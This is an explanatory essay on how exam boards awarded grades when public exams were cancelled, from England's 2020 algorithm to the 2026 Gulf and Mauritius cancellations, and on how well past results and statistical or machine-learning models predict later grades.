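# Grading without exams: whether past performance can fairly show what a student knows now

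## How students have been graded when exams were cancelled

Grading without exams means giving students a final grade in a subject when the exam that would have decided it is cancelled. These are public exams, for which a board independent of the school sets the same papers for every candidate, has its own examiners mark them and issues a certificate with the result. Since 2020, boards have cancelled such exams because of a pandemic, a war, torrential rain and street unrest, sometimes for a whole country and sometimes for a single day's papers. Students generally received grades anyway. The boards based these mostly on existing records, such as the student's schoolwork, a teacher's opinion or the results of earlier students at the same school.

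### Why the grades still have to come out

Most people who rely on an exam grade have never met the student. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report by England's school exam regulator, names sixth forms (the last two years of school), universities and employers as the bodies that select students by grade. British universities usually make conditional offers, so an applicant's place depends on getting, say, an A and two Bs that summer. Employers may ask for a pass in English or mathematics many years later. For someone who leaves education at 16 or 18, the certificate may be the only outside evidence of what they learned at school.

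When exams are cancelled, universities still have to decide who gets a place for the autumn. Roger Taylor told MPs in September 2020, in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, that the "primary objective" that year was to let young people move on to sixth form, college, university, work or training. Similarly, in *June 2026 exams in Bahrain*, Tucker (2026) told schools on behalf of the Cambridge exam board that candidates needed certification to progress with their education.

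Taylor told the MPs that Ofqual had advised in March 2020 that holding socially distanced exams would be the best way to produce valid qualifications. The government decided that this was not viable because students had missed teaching and parents were likely to worry about sending children back into schools.

Authorities have also wanted substitute grades to be accepted as ordinary ones. Ofqual (2020) assured schools in June that certificates would look the same as in any other year. This is probably kind to students, who did not choose to miss their exams, but it sets a demanding standard. An employer who reads the certificate in 2035 will take the grade as evidence of current competence, meaning what the student knew and could do in the subject at the date the grade certifies, as if the student had sat the exams.

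### The exams, and the records that can replace them

A handful of qualifications come up repeatedly:

- GCSEs are the exams that students in England take at 16, usually in eight or more subjects.
- A levels are the exams that students in England take at 18, typically in three subjects after two years of study. British boards sell international versions of both GCSEs and A levels to schools abroad.
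- The International Baccalaureate (IB) is an organisation whose two-year Diploma Programme leads to university. It normally grades each subject from 1 to 7 on coursework and exams together.
- India's Class 10 and Class 12 board exams come at the end of the tenth and twelfth years of school, at about 16 and 18. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) runs them for many schools in India and for Indian schools overseas.

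A school or college that enters students for a public exam is called a centre. It may also enter private candidates, who sit the exam there but were taught elsewhere or studied on their own. They are normally a minor administrative category, but they are seriously difficult to grade when exams are cancelled because the centre may know almost nothing about them.

Schools usually have plenty of past results for everyone else. A-level students have results from earlier public exams such as GCSEs, known as prior attainment. Outside examiners marked those papers, which is a great advantage, but the results are two years old and the student may not have taken the same subject at 16. Mock exams, called pre-boards in India, are practice papers that the school sets before the real exam, so they are closer in time and content. However, conditions and marking vary from school to school, and some students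 treat mocks as practice that does not count.

Coursework is work students complete during the course, such as an essay, an experiment or a portfolio. In many subjects it counts towards the final grade anyway, so an exam board may already have a system for checking how teachers mark it. It tends to test different things from a timed paper, which is normally why courses have both.

Students have also been graded on their teachers' judgement. One form of this is the predicted grade, a teacher's forecast of a student's final grade, made for university applications and so usually months before the exam. Teachers have seen far more of a student than an examiner will, but they also have reasons to be optimistic on the student's behalf.

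The remaining record, a school's past results, shows how earlier students, rather than the one being graded, did in the same subject, perhaps with the same teachers. An authority can use these results to check whether a school's forecasts look too generous, or feed them into a statistical model along with other data. A grade produced by such a formula or model is called a calculated grade.

### From the pandemic to Mauritius

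The best-known case is England, where the government cancelled that summer's exams on 18 March 2020 to slow the spread of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools and colleges to rank their students and to give each one a "centre assessment grade" in every subject, which was the grade the student would most likely have got had exams gone ahead. These grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual found that some schools had been more generous than others.

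The grades that students received on results day, 13 August (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), were calculated grades from a model that drew on each school's past results. Four days later, in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised and announced that every student would get the centre assessment grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The education secretary, Williamson (2020), conceded in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that the process had led to more inconsistency and unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland dropped similar models the same summer.

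The International Baccalaureate (IB) cancelled the exams due between 30 April and 22 May 2020 but still promised students their diplomas or course certificates (*May 2020 examinations will no longer be held*, 2020). The grades, released on 5 July, combined coursework, predicted grades and an adjustment for each subject in each school. According to the IB's *Awarding May 2020 results further information* (2020), the adjustment reflected how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students tended to do better or worse in exams than in coursework. In August the IB (2020) stressed that it had not based this adjustment on the performance of previous cohorts. That seems right only in a narrow sense, because although a school gained nothing directly from having had high scorers, the IB could hardly have measured the accuracy of past predictions without past results.

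About 700 of the 3,020 schools asked for a review. The IB then raised many grades to match the student's coursework and lowered none. A student who had received a 4 in July, with a predicted grade of 6 and a 5 for coursework, now had a 5. Schools received the new grades on 17 August, the day of England's reversal.

England cancelled its summer exams again in 2021, but did not use the model this time. Schools awarded teacher-assessed grades, which were supposed to reflect the standard at which each student was performing, based on work the student had actually done. The centre assessment grades of 2020 had been forecasts, so they could give a student credit for progress that the teacher expected but had not yet seen. Exams returned in summer 2022, as Ofqual's *Background information for special consideration in GCSE, AS and A level* records.

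The next big round of cancellations came in spring 2026, when war between Iran and the United States and Israel made exams unsafe across the Gulf. News On AIR's *CBSE Cancels Class 12 Exams in West Asia Region* (2026) reported the announcement by India's Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) on 15 March, one day before the next papers were due. The board cancelled Class 12 papers in 40 subjects in Bahrain, Iran, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Education UAE (2026) reported that it had also cancelled Class 10 exams in the region. CBSE worked out the missing Class 12 marks under a special assessment scheme and published results for regular students on 13 May, the same day as in India.

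Students petitioned India's Supreme Court. In September, the CBSE agreed to hold the missing exams after all (Saseendran, *CBSE announces special Class 12 re-exams for UAE, GCC students*). They were scheduled for 23 to 28 October, more than five months after the original results (Vasundharadevi, 2026, *CBSE announces Class 12 special exam schedule for students*). Any student who sat a paper would have to keep the new mark, even if it was lower.

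The British boards and the IB also cancelled exams. Saseendran (2026) reports in *UK's OxfordAQA cancels IGCSE and A Level exams in UAE* that Cambridge, Pearson and OxfordAQA all replaced their exams in the UAE with evidence of students' work, and that OxfordAQA also considered results students had already "banked". Where exams were unsafe, the IB used predicted grades, additional supporting evidence and coursework marked by its own examiners (IB, 2026).

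Reactions to the British boards' grades varied widely. *UAE schools celebrate record A-level success and 100% pass rates* (Husain, 2026) reported that 54% of A-level entries at Jebel Ali School in Dubai got an A* or A, up from 30% the year before. A month later, *Heads in Middle East hit out at ‘incomprehensible’ grades* (Tes, 2026) quoted school leaders in the region who called the process "a shambles" and said the grades for entire cohorts made no sense to them. One school's jump could reflect a strong year group, and heads are more likely to complain about low grades than high ones, so neither report shows whether the grades were accurate.

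Mauritius lost only one day of exams, on 13 October 2026, when the authorities closed schools in parts of the island after a night of unrest that began when a police officer shot a young woman (Reuters, *Mauritius temporarily closes schools after night of unrest over police shooting*, 2026). Eight papers did not go ahead in the School Certificate and Higher School Certificate, which students take through Cambridge at roughly the GCSE and A-level stages. The head of the local exam body at first spoke of rescheduling them (Le Mauricien, *Examens reportés*, 2026), but Cambridge refused to write replacements. It argued that papers for Mauritius alone would be too hard to mark and grade to the same standard as those that candidates elsewhere had already sat (allAfrica, *Épreuves annulées du 13 octobre*, 2026).

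Cambridge is instead estimating each missing mark from the papers the candidate sat in the same subject. Under the method in Cambridge International Education's *Special consideration*, the board finds the candidate's position among all the candidates on those papers, assumes the same position on the missing paper and awards the mark that normally goes with it. If a student did better than 70% of the others on two papers, the student gets the mark that would beat 70% of them on the third. The board does not use mock results or teachers' forecasts, and the new certificates will not show that a mark was estimated. Cambridge used the same method for Mauritius in 2021, when heavy rain stopped some papers.

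The circumstances here are about as favourable as they get for an estimate, because the evidence is recent and comes from real exam papers. Some parents still objected. One mother, in allAfrica's *Les épreuves annulées et le précédent de 2021 relancent les interrogations* (2026), asked what would happen to students who had improved since their mocks. The method is better than she feared, because such improvement ought to show up in the other papers. A father whose child had missed the mechanics paper made the stronger objection that mechanics calls for applied skills that the rest of a mathematics exam may not test. By late November some parents wanted either new papers or 100% for every candidate on the missing ones, according to Le Mauricien's *Examens de SC et de HSC* (2026). A mark of 100% for everyone would give a university no information about any of them. The request for new papers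 is harder to dismiss, and the government had made it too. 5plus.mu's *Examens du SC et HSC* (2026) reported that the education ministry would now seek to add terms for such emergencies to its agreement with Cambridge.

The boards in these cases used different records and treated them in different ways, and some of the resulting grades were surely more accurate than others. But each board had to grade students who had sat only part of the exam or none of it, and had to base those grades largely on records of the past. They all needed to know whether such records can fairly show what a student can do now.

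## The argument from past results to present competence

Before an exam board can grade students without exams, it has to decide what the grades should represent. This question doesn't arise in an ordinary year, because the June exams show both what students know and how they perform in an exam hall, and universities also treat the results as a rough guide to students' futures. Without exams, a student's grade in a subject could differ depending on which of these the board tries to assess.

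### Four grades for one student

Take Leila, an invented student who is due to sit A-level chemistry in June. The government cancels the exams in March. Her school could make a respectable case for any of four grades:

- C, for the work she has already done. She started the course slowly, and two years of tests and homework average out at a C.
- B, for her current competence. Much of the subject fell into place after Christmas, and by June she can do most of what a B requires.
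- A, for the exam she would have sat. Leila always revises furiously in the last few weeks before an exam, but this year she had no exam to revise for.
- A*, for her potential. Her teacher thinks she would get there with another year.

The A is awkward because Leila would have earned it honestly, but by learning things in May that she never learned. A university that admits her on an A will get a student who knows a B's worth of chemistry. But a B puts her behind last year's students through no fault of her own, since they also crammed for their As and had probably forgotten a good deal by October. Another student might have the competence for an A but get a C in the exam because they panic in exam halls.

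### What England asked its teachers for

In 2020 England asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got in the exams, which for Leila was an A. That April, Ofqual warned teachers in *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) not to confuse this with the grade a student was "currently working at", with a target grade (which schools often set a little high to motivate students), or with the predicted grade on a university application. It also said that teachers should allow for illness that had affected a student's mock exam.

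In its June 2020 guide for students, parents and teachers, Ofqual told schools to consider how much more English a student still learning the language would probably have picked up by the exam. But it also told heads to be cautious about any work done after schools closed on 20 March if it suggested a change in performance, because the change might well reflect the student's working conditions. This was sensible, since it is hard to know who did what at home, but it left students who really had improved in April with very little way to prove it. Ofqual's answer for students who had improved significantly since their mocks was that teachers should look at all the evidence and not rely on the mock alone.

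For 2021, the government's guidance, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2021* (2021), told teachers to grade the standard at which the student was performing "now, not their potential", which would give Leila a B. Ofqual and the Department for Education, in *How GCSE, AS and A level grades should be awarded* (2021), decided against asking what a student might have achieved without the pandemic. Teachers would have had to imagine events that never took place, and people reading the certificate could not have told whether it showed what the student knew or might have known. They also dropped the 2020 question about the cancelled exam, because a year of disrupted schooling had made it harder to answer.

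Ofqual's detailed instructions were less clear-cut. *Information for heads of centre, heads of department and teachers* (2021) told schools to consider how each student had performed "over the course of study" and let them use evidence from any point in it, but advised that recent work was likely to be more representative. One teacher could average Leila's two years and arrive at a C, while another who relied mainly on her May tests could arrive at a B, and both could say they had followed the instructions. Schools also assessed students only on the material they had been taught, so the same grade could cover more of the syllabus at one school than at another.

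The exam boards expected recent work to count. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ, 2021), which speaks for the boards, published a worked example of a student who got a grade 7 in a mock exam in October 2020, on the GCSE scale of 9 (highest) to 1. The student then scored 20 out of 25 on a classroom assessment in December and 19 out of 25 on a homework task in January. In May the student took further assessments with exam board materials and scored 36 and 37 out of 45 on the two that counted. The teacher awarded an 8. Under this approach the mock was one piece of evidence among several, and newer evidence could outweigh it.

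### Five premises

The argument that records of the past can support a fair grade has five premises:

1. The grade should state the student's current competence.
2. The records reflect that competence, or it has changed since only in predictable ways.
3. Links found in earlier cohorts, such as the link between GCSE and A-level results, hold for this student.
4. The errors that remain are small and fall evenly.
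5. It is permissible to grade a person by an estimate.

If all five are true, a board can fairly grade Leila from her records.

It seems obvious that a grade should state competence, and English officials mostly talk as if it were, though their wording tends to require a little more. Ofqual (2026) describes its role as ensuring that qualifications "reliably indicate the knowledge, skills and understanding students have demonstrated". Leila may know enough chemistry for a B in June, but she has not demonstrated it unless somebody tests her on it. If "demonstrated" is read strictly, a grade calculated from other students' results fails this standard, however accurate it is. The premise therefore has to mean that a well-founded estimate of competence is enough. The 2020 question of what grade Leila would have got in the exam is a serious alternative to this premise. A grade that answers it is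 at least the same kind of thing as the previous year's grades, and universities choose between applicants from both years.

The premise about records can hold even if students improve between the mock and the summer, as long as the board can tell from the records who will gain and how much. If everyone gained one grade between January and June, a board could add one grade to every mock result and be right every time. But suppose two students both got a C in January, and one then gains two grades while the other gains none. The average gain is one grade, so a board that adds the average to each result gives both students a B, when one should get an A and the other a C.

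Applying links from earlier cohorts to Leila takes two inferences, first from past years to this year, and then from this year's students in general to her. Ofqual and the Department for Education conceded in 2021 that the first can fail. They explained that schools could make forecasts in 2020 because their students had had much the same education as earlier year groups, but the students of 2021 had not. A war that closes schools for weeks would presumably raise the same difficulty.

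Even in an ordinary year the second step is hard, because Leila belongs to many groups, such as students with her GCSE grades, students at her school and students who revise late. Past results differ between these groups, so her forecast depends on which one the board picks. Students in a narrower group are more like her, but there are fewer past results to use, and a group that matched her in every respect would contain only her.

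The errors presumably have to be small relative to the decisions that depend on them, and a single grade can decide a university place. The requirement that errors fall evenly is harder to meet, because they can cancel out nationally and still fall on the same kind of student every time. If every late improver lost a grade and an equal number of students who had peaked early gained one, a regulator who checked only the national totals would find nothing wrong.

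The last premise is a moral claim, so data cannot establish it. Someone could accept that a forecast of Leila's grade is extremely accurate and still think it wrong for a board to put that grade on her certificate.

Different schemes depend on different premises. The Mauritius estimates hardly depended on whether students had changed, because Cambridge based them on papers from the same exam session. A teacher in England who graded Leila in 2021 mainly on tests from May would hardly have needed links from earlier cohorts. Schemes that have only old results depend most on all five premises.

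### Why the best estimate depends on other students

Suppose that Leila does have a recent test score, and it is 75. According to test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with marks, we should estimate her competence at 75 only if the test is perfect.

A mark is partly luck. Test theorists use the term "true score" for the average mark a student would get over many equivalent versions of the same test. They use "reliability" for the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between students, which runs from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). Truman Kelley, an American psychologist, gave a formula in the 1920s for estimating the true score from a single mark:

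estimated true score = reliability × mark + (1 − reliability) × group mean

If the reliability is 0.8 and the average mark in Leila's group, which might be her school, is 60, her estimate is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 72. Tom also scored 75, but his group averages 50, so his estimate is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. With the boundary for an A at 71, Leila gets an A and Tom does not, even if their answers were identical.

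True scores around 75 are rarer in a group that averages 50, so a mark of 75 there more often comes from a slightly weaker student on a good day. To derive the formula, let T be the variance (the usual measure of spread) of the true scores in a group, and let E be the variance that luck adds. The marks then have variance T + E, and the reliability is T / (T + E). The best straight-line estimate of true scores from marks has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the marks. Because luck is unrelated to the true score, the covariance is T, so the slope is T / (T + E), which is the reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, each mark above the group's average adds 0.8 to the estimated true score. Leila is 15 marks above her group's average of 60, so her estimated true score is 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 72.

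The gain in accuracy is modest. If marks in both groups have a standard deviation of 15, their variance is 225, of which 180 comes from differences in true scores and 45 from luck. A raw mark then typically misses the true score by about 6.7 marks (the square root of 45), and Kelley's estimate by 6. The errors shrink by about a tenth, but everyone in Tom's group starts two marks behind everyone in Leila's.

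A statistician could defend this trade. On average, students in Tom's group who score 75 have a true score of 70, so reporting 75 overstates their true scores more than those of students in Leila's group. But Tom's own true score could be 78, and an estimate of 70 would then be too low for him. The disagreement is over whether to treat students as equal when they have the same mark or the same best estimate. For ordinary exams, exam boards have long used the mark, so two candidates with 75 on the same papers get the same grade, whatever schools they attend.

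The two-mark gap also depends on the test being fairly reliable. The gap equals (1 − reliability) times the difference between the group averages, so it grows as the evidence about the student gets weaker and the best estimate depends more on other people's results. With a reliability of 0.5, Leila's estimate would be 67.5 and Tom's 62.5. With no mark for either student, their estimates would be 60 and 50, the averages of their groups.

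### Exams make mistakes too

Anyone who defends estimates can fairly reply that exams are unreliable as well, and the evidence is worse than most parents would guess. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, an Ofqual study, used the checks that English exam boards make on their own examiners. Senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for a sample of real answers, and the boards slip these answers unannounced into the ordinary examiners' marking. The study drew on some 16.4 million comparisons of marks, nearly all of this kind, from summer 2017, and calculated how often a student would get the grade that the definitive marks would have given. For a single GCSE, AS or A-level paper, the averages by subject included:

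| Subject | Chance that one paper gets its definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 86.1% |
| Physics | 80.5% |
| Biology | 79.2% |
| French | 74.1% |
| Psychology | 64.0% |
| Geography | 60.2% |
| Economics | 58.0% |
| English literature | 51.0% |
| History | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 44.6% |

Grades for whole qualifications are more reliable than grades for single papers, because harsh marking on one paper tends to cancel out generous marking on another. Even so, the chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95% for every qualification.

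Some newspapers took this to mean that up to 40% of grades were wrong. Ofqual replied, as Tes' *Need to know* (2018) reported, that a different mark is not automatically incorrect. If the definitive mark for a sociology essay is 18 out of 25, another competent examiner might justify 17 or 19. This is a fair point, and it means the figures somewhat overstate outright error. But it does not help a student who needs a 4 in English for a college place and gets a 3 from the stricter of two competent examiners.

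These figures cover only marking, not the luck of which questions come up or how the student feels that morning. *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades?* (Gill, 2020) gives an idea of how much a student's results vary within one exam season. It compares grades on individual papers and pieces of coursework from summer 2019 with the same students' grades for the whole subject. On average, only 48% of GCSE students and 50% of A-level students got the same grade on one component as they did overall, although around nine in ten were within one grade. The grades differ partly because different papers test different things, so the comparison is not a clean measure of good and bad days. But each component also counted towards the overall grade, which must have made the agreement higher than it would be between two separate exams.

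In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) name exam anxiety, last-minute revision and the particular mix of questions as likely sources of unpredictable variation in a normal year's results. They also point out that exams partly test skill at taking exams. They did not measure these effects separately, but the exam boards evidently believe that a candidate's circumstances on the day can affect the result, since they normally make allowances for candidates who are ill or recently bereaved.

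An English exam gives the definitive grade only about half the time. One reason to expect more of a forecast is that its errors may not partly cancel across subjects, as marking errors do. An examiner who is a bit harsh on Leila's chemistry script has no influence on whoever marks her biology. If luck typically shifts her mark by 6 in each of three subjects, independently, her average will typically be off by only about 3.5. But if a forecast puts her 6 marks too low in all three because she improved after her mocks, her average will also be 6 marks too low. Adding more subjects does not reduce that error, and neither does running the same formula again.

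A noisy exam still depends on what the student knows that day. If Leila learns another topic in May, her chance of a better grade goes up, even with an erratic examiner. Once a board has closed the records, she could learn the whole syllabus without changing her forecast. This is probably why even a little new measurement is so useful. Gill calculated that questions worth about 20 marks from a GCSE maths paper would have matched students' final grades roughly as well as England's 2020 model did, when both started from the correct rank order within each school.

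Exams also leave a script that somebody else can mark again. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports 389,730 requests for reviews of GCSE results from summer 2025, covering 2.7% of all entries for individual components. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found a marking error in 38.8% of the GCSE, AS and A-level components they examined that summer. The rate for all papers is likely to be much lower, because schools ask for reviews of the results that look wrong. But reviewers could find those errors because they had scripts to check. In 2020 Ofqual refused to let students appeal against their teachers' judgement, partly because it believed that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge how students would have done in exams that never took place.

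The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a student who panics in every exam will do worse than they should in all of them, and sitting more papers will not cancel that out. For that student an exam has the same fault as a bad forecast, and a teacher who has watched them work for two years may well judge their ability better. Stratton and colleagues met this difficulty when they studied the grades teachers gave in 2020, which followed students' earlier exam results slightly more closely than exam grades normally do. The teachers may have filtered out bad luck in exams, or they may have relied too much on old results and missed the students who had changed. The researchers could not tell which, because there were no exams to compare against.

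The noise in exams also limits how accurate any forecast can appear, because researchers usually test forecasts against exam grades from a normal year. Even a forecaster who knew every student's exact competence would disagree with a large share of the grades in English or history, and with far fewer in mathematics. A match rate of 60% might therefore be excellent in history but poor in mathematics.

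## How well earlier exam results predict later grades

Earlier public exams are probably the best test of the second premise, that a student's records still reflect their current competence, because teachers' optimism cannot have distorted the results. England has the data for this test, since in a normal year researchers can use GCSE grades to forecast A-level grades and compare the forecasts with the actual grades.

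### Forecasting A levels from GCSEs

In the summer of 2020, when exams were cancelled, Anders, Dilnot and colleagues tried to predict A-level grades from GCSE results in *Grade Expectations* (2020). They published a fuller version in a journal as *Grade expectations* (2022). They used the records of 238,898 students at state and private schools who took A levels in 2008 and received 639,298 grades between them. For each student, they had a total points score and, for each of 57 GCSE subjects, either the grade or a record that the student had not taken it.

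The researchers compared two methods, fitting a separate model for each A-level subject. The first was a type of regression called an ordered probit. It adds up points for each GCSE grade to place the student on a hidden scale of A-level performance, then calculates the probability of each A-level grade. The second was a random forest, a machine-learning method that built 2,000 decision trees, each from a different random sample of students. Each tree sorts students by a series of questions, such as whether they got at least a B in GCSE maths, and the forecast is the grade predicted by the most trees. A random forest can detect combinations that the regression misses, such as when one GCSE result helps predict the A-level grade only for students who are weak in another GCSE subject.

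The extra flexibility made almost no difference. The regression correctly forecast the best three A levels of 27% of students, and the forest 26%. The regression's forecasts were one grade out in total for another 34% of students, at least two grades too high for 25%, and at least two grades too low for 14%. For a single A level, just under half of the forecasts were exactly right.

Even the 27% figure slightly overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because the researchers added up the errors across the three subjects. If a student was forecast an A in chemistry and a B in biology but got the reverse, the errors cancelled out and the forecast counted as correct. That may be fine for a university that only wants an A and a B in any order, but not for a certificate that names the subjects.

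For comparison, an earlier study by Murphy and Wyness found that teachers' predicted grades were right for 16% of university applicants. Those teachers also had to predict A*, a grade that did not exist in 2008, so the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. Gill Wyness, who worked on both studies, did not want computers to take over. She said in a press release, *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'* (Vinter, 2020), that the research showed how hard the teachers' job was.

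### Whether the same subject at GCSE helps

The share of students with correct forecasts rose to about one in three among those who had taken a related GCSE at 16 for each of their three A levels. The researchers count this as an improvement, but most of it could reflect these students' higher attainment. Of this group, 35% got AAB or better at A level, against 19% of all students, and high achievers are easier to forecast because many of them get As, the top grade in 2008. In the full sample, the model was right for 55% of high achievers, 19% of middle achievers (CCC to ABB) and 23% of low achievers. Applying those rates to the mix of students with related GCSEs gives about 32%, close to the one in three observed.

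Accuracy rose to 62% for high achievers but fell to 12% for low achievers. The comparison with the full sample is rough because some students in it took only one or two A levels, so there were fewer grades to predict wrongly.

Other evidence suggests that the related GCSE adds little to a prediction that already uses a student's other grades. Benton and Lin (2011), in *Investigating the relationship between A level results and prior attainment at GCSE*, studied 4.9 million entries for A levels and for AS levels, which students took a year into the course. The correlation between a student's average GCSE grade and their later grade was 0.609. Giving separate weight to related subjects raised this only to 0.621. In Cambridge Assessment's *GCSE to A Level*, correlations between grades in the same subject at 16 and 18 range from 0.43 in information technology to 0.63 in biology. Averaging eight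 or more subjects evens out a lot of luck, which may be why the average predicts later grades about as well as the one GCSE that seems most relevant.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Among high achievers with related GCSEs, the model got over 80% of maths grades exactly right. Among middle and low achievers, maths and chemistry were the hardest of the five most popular subjects to forecast, and English literature and history the easiest. The likely reason for the poor maths forecasts is that students with similar GCSEs cope very differently with A-level maths. Inconsistent marking can't explain them, because examiners mark maths far more consistently than English literature. Forecasts were even worse in popular subjects without a related GCSE, such as economics and psychology, and worst in law.

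### Why a high correlation still gives many wrong grades

A correlation of 0.6 is strong by social science standards, and students with good GCSEs tend to get good A levels. But when Benton and Lin used the 2009 links between GCSEs and later grades to forecast the 2010 grades, they got only 40.2% exactly right. Adding the student's sex and region, the type of school and several other facts raised this to 40.6%.

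To see how this happens, suppose that scores in an earlier exam and marks in a later one both average 60, with a standard deviation of 15, and that their correlation is 0.8. This is much better than the real figure. Suppose also that the later marks follow a bell curve around the forecast and that each grade is ten marks wide, with a C from 55 to 65, a B from 65 to 75 and an A for anything above. The best forecast is then:

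forecast mark = 60 + 0.8 × (earlier score − 60)

Priya, an invented student, scored 60 in the earlier exam, so her forecast is 60, in the middle of a C. The later marks of students with her score vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.8²), which is 9. Priya gets a C only if her mark is within 5 points of the forecast, which has a 42% chance of happening. She has a 90% chance of being within one grade of a C.

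The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the errors | Chance of exactly a C | Chance of a B, C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.0 marks | 32% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 9.0 marks | 42% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 marks | 56% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 4.7 marks | 71% | over 99% |

The correlation has to reach about 0.87 before Priya's forecast is more likely to be right than wrong. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the typical error to only 12 marks, from 15 with no information. Real forecasts do somewhat better than the first row of the table, partly because many students are bunched in the top grade, which has no upper limit.

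The formula also pulls forecasts towards the middle, much as Kelley's does with estimates and the group average. A student who scored 90 in the earlier exam gets a forecast of 84, and one who scored 30 gets a forecast of 36. This is correct on average, because some of the students who scored 90 were lucky that day and others will find the next course harder. But the forecasts are less spread out than the marks will be, so only 11% of students have a forecast of an A, while about 16% will get one.

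A board could correct the number of As by lowering the boundary until 16% of forecasts were As, but it still would not know which students with middling forecasts would do very well. Students who will get 90 in the later exam averaged 84 in the earlier one, so their average forecast is only 79. Real forecasts for low achievers also tend to be too close to the average. The A-level model predicted grades that were too high for 57% of these students and too low for 20%.

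### State school students who beat their forecasts

The most worrying result in *Grade expectations* is that the model's forecasts were at least two grades too low for 23% of high achievers at non-selective state schools, compared with 11% of those at private schools and grammar schools (state schools that select students by an entrance test). Within the state sector, forecasts were also too low more often for poorer students than for better-off ones. The gap was 12 percentage points among high achievers and 6 among middle achievers.

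Teachers' prejudices played no part in the model, and its main version did not use school type or family background. The researchers concluded that these students' performance varies more between 16 and 18. Lindsey Macmillan, one of the four researchers, said in the press release that straight-A students at private and grammar schools are more likely to remain straight-A students, while comprehensive students' grades change more.

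This may be right, but the figures don't show that it is. The researchers grouped students by the A-level grades they eventually got, so their high achievers include everyone who did unexpectedly well and leave out everyone who was expected to do well and didn't. Grouping them this way makes low forecasts more common among high achievers, especially at schools where the average forecast is lower.

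To extend the earlier example, suppose forecasts are equally accurate and equally spread out at two schools, but average 60 at one and 70 at the other. Students who end up with 90 had an average forecast of 79 at the first school and 83 at the second. Top students at the first school therefore beat their forecasts by more, even though their results are no harder to predict and the forecasts are unbiased at both schools. By the same reasoning, forecasts for low achievers should be too high more often at stronger schools. The researchers found this pattern, with forecasts too high for 77% of low achievers at grammar schools and 65% at private schools, compared with 56% at non-selective state schools.

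A better test would group students by forecast instead of result. Suppose we take everyone whose forecast was BBB:

- If state school students average BBB but their results are more spread out in both directions than those of private school students, they really are more volatile.
- If they average ABB, the model is wrong about them in a predictable way, and including school type should help to correct it.
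- If their results have the same average and spread as those of private school students, the original gap came from the way the researchers grouped the students.

The researchers tried adding sex, ethnicity, family background and school type, and overall accuracy stayed at 27%. The gap between schools could still have narrowed, but the article gives only overall rates for this version. Checking the gap would not by itself show why state school students had done better than expected. Their GCSEs might have understated what they knew at 16, or they might have learned more afterwards. A second good test at 16 would help show which is true. The researchers also suggest that a low prediction from a teacher may spur some poorer students to work harder.

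Without exams, a board can correct a predictable error, but it cannot tell from GCSEs alone which of the volatile students have moved up.

### Newer models and richer records

The A-level data is from 2008, and machine learning has improved enormously since the researchers did their work. A modern model, or a fuller record of each student, could plausibly predict grades much better. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but none reports how often a model gets a student's exact exam grade right.

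The most closely related study is *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025), which used Danish students' middle and high school grades to forecast who would finish a degree. One of its models was a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, which read each student's grades as a sequence. Given one student who finished and one who did not, the transformer scored the finisher higher 69.6% of the time. The figure was 68.5% for an ordinary logistic regression and up to 64.6% for a ranking based on average grade and degree programme. Using the grades in more detail improved the forecasts, and the transformer added about one percentage point over the logistic regression.

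More complex models are sometimes clearly more accurate. In *Explainable AI for Predicting and Understanding Mathematics Achievement* (2025), they were consistently better than a linear model at predicting maths scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. But even at best, they explained only 38% of the variation between students, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62, which is roughly what Benton and Lin got from average GCSE grades.

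*Machine Learning Grade Prediction Using Students' Grades and Demographics* (Sonkhanani, Chibaya and Nyirenda, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 95% for predicting whether students pass or fail. Its figures imply that about 80% of the students used to test the model passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. For actual marks, linear regression explained 70% of the variation and did better than the random forest. In Priya's example, that would give the exact grade a little under half the time. The task was also easier than forecasting A levels from GCSEs, because first-semester grades were used to predict second-semester grades. The paper describes the students as secondary pupils, but the data includes marital status and evening attendance, which makes them sound more like university students.

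Richer records have not helped much in the other studies. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used surveys of American families from a child's birth to age 9, with over 15,000 variables. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15, such as whether the child had taken honours classes. For the typical outcome, the best model explained only one percentage point more of the variation than a regression on a single variable. Most of these outcomes are not exam results, and six years is a long gap, so exam forecasts should do better. The researchers also did not test newer models designed for tables of data.

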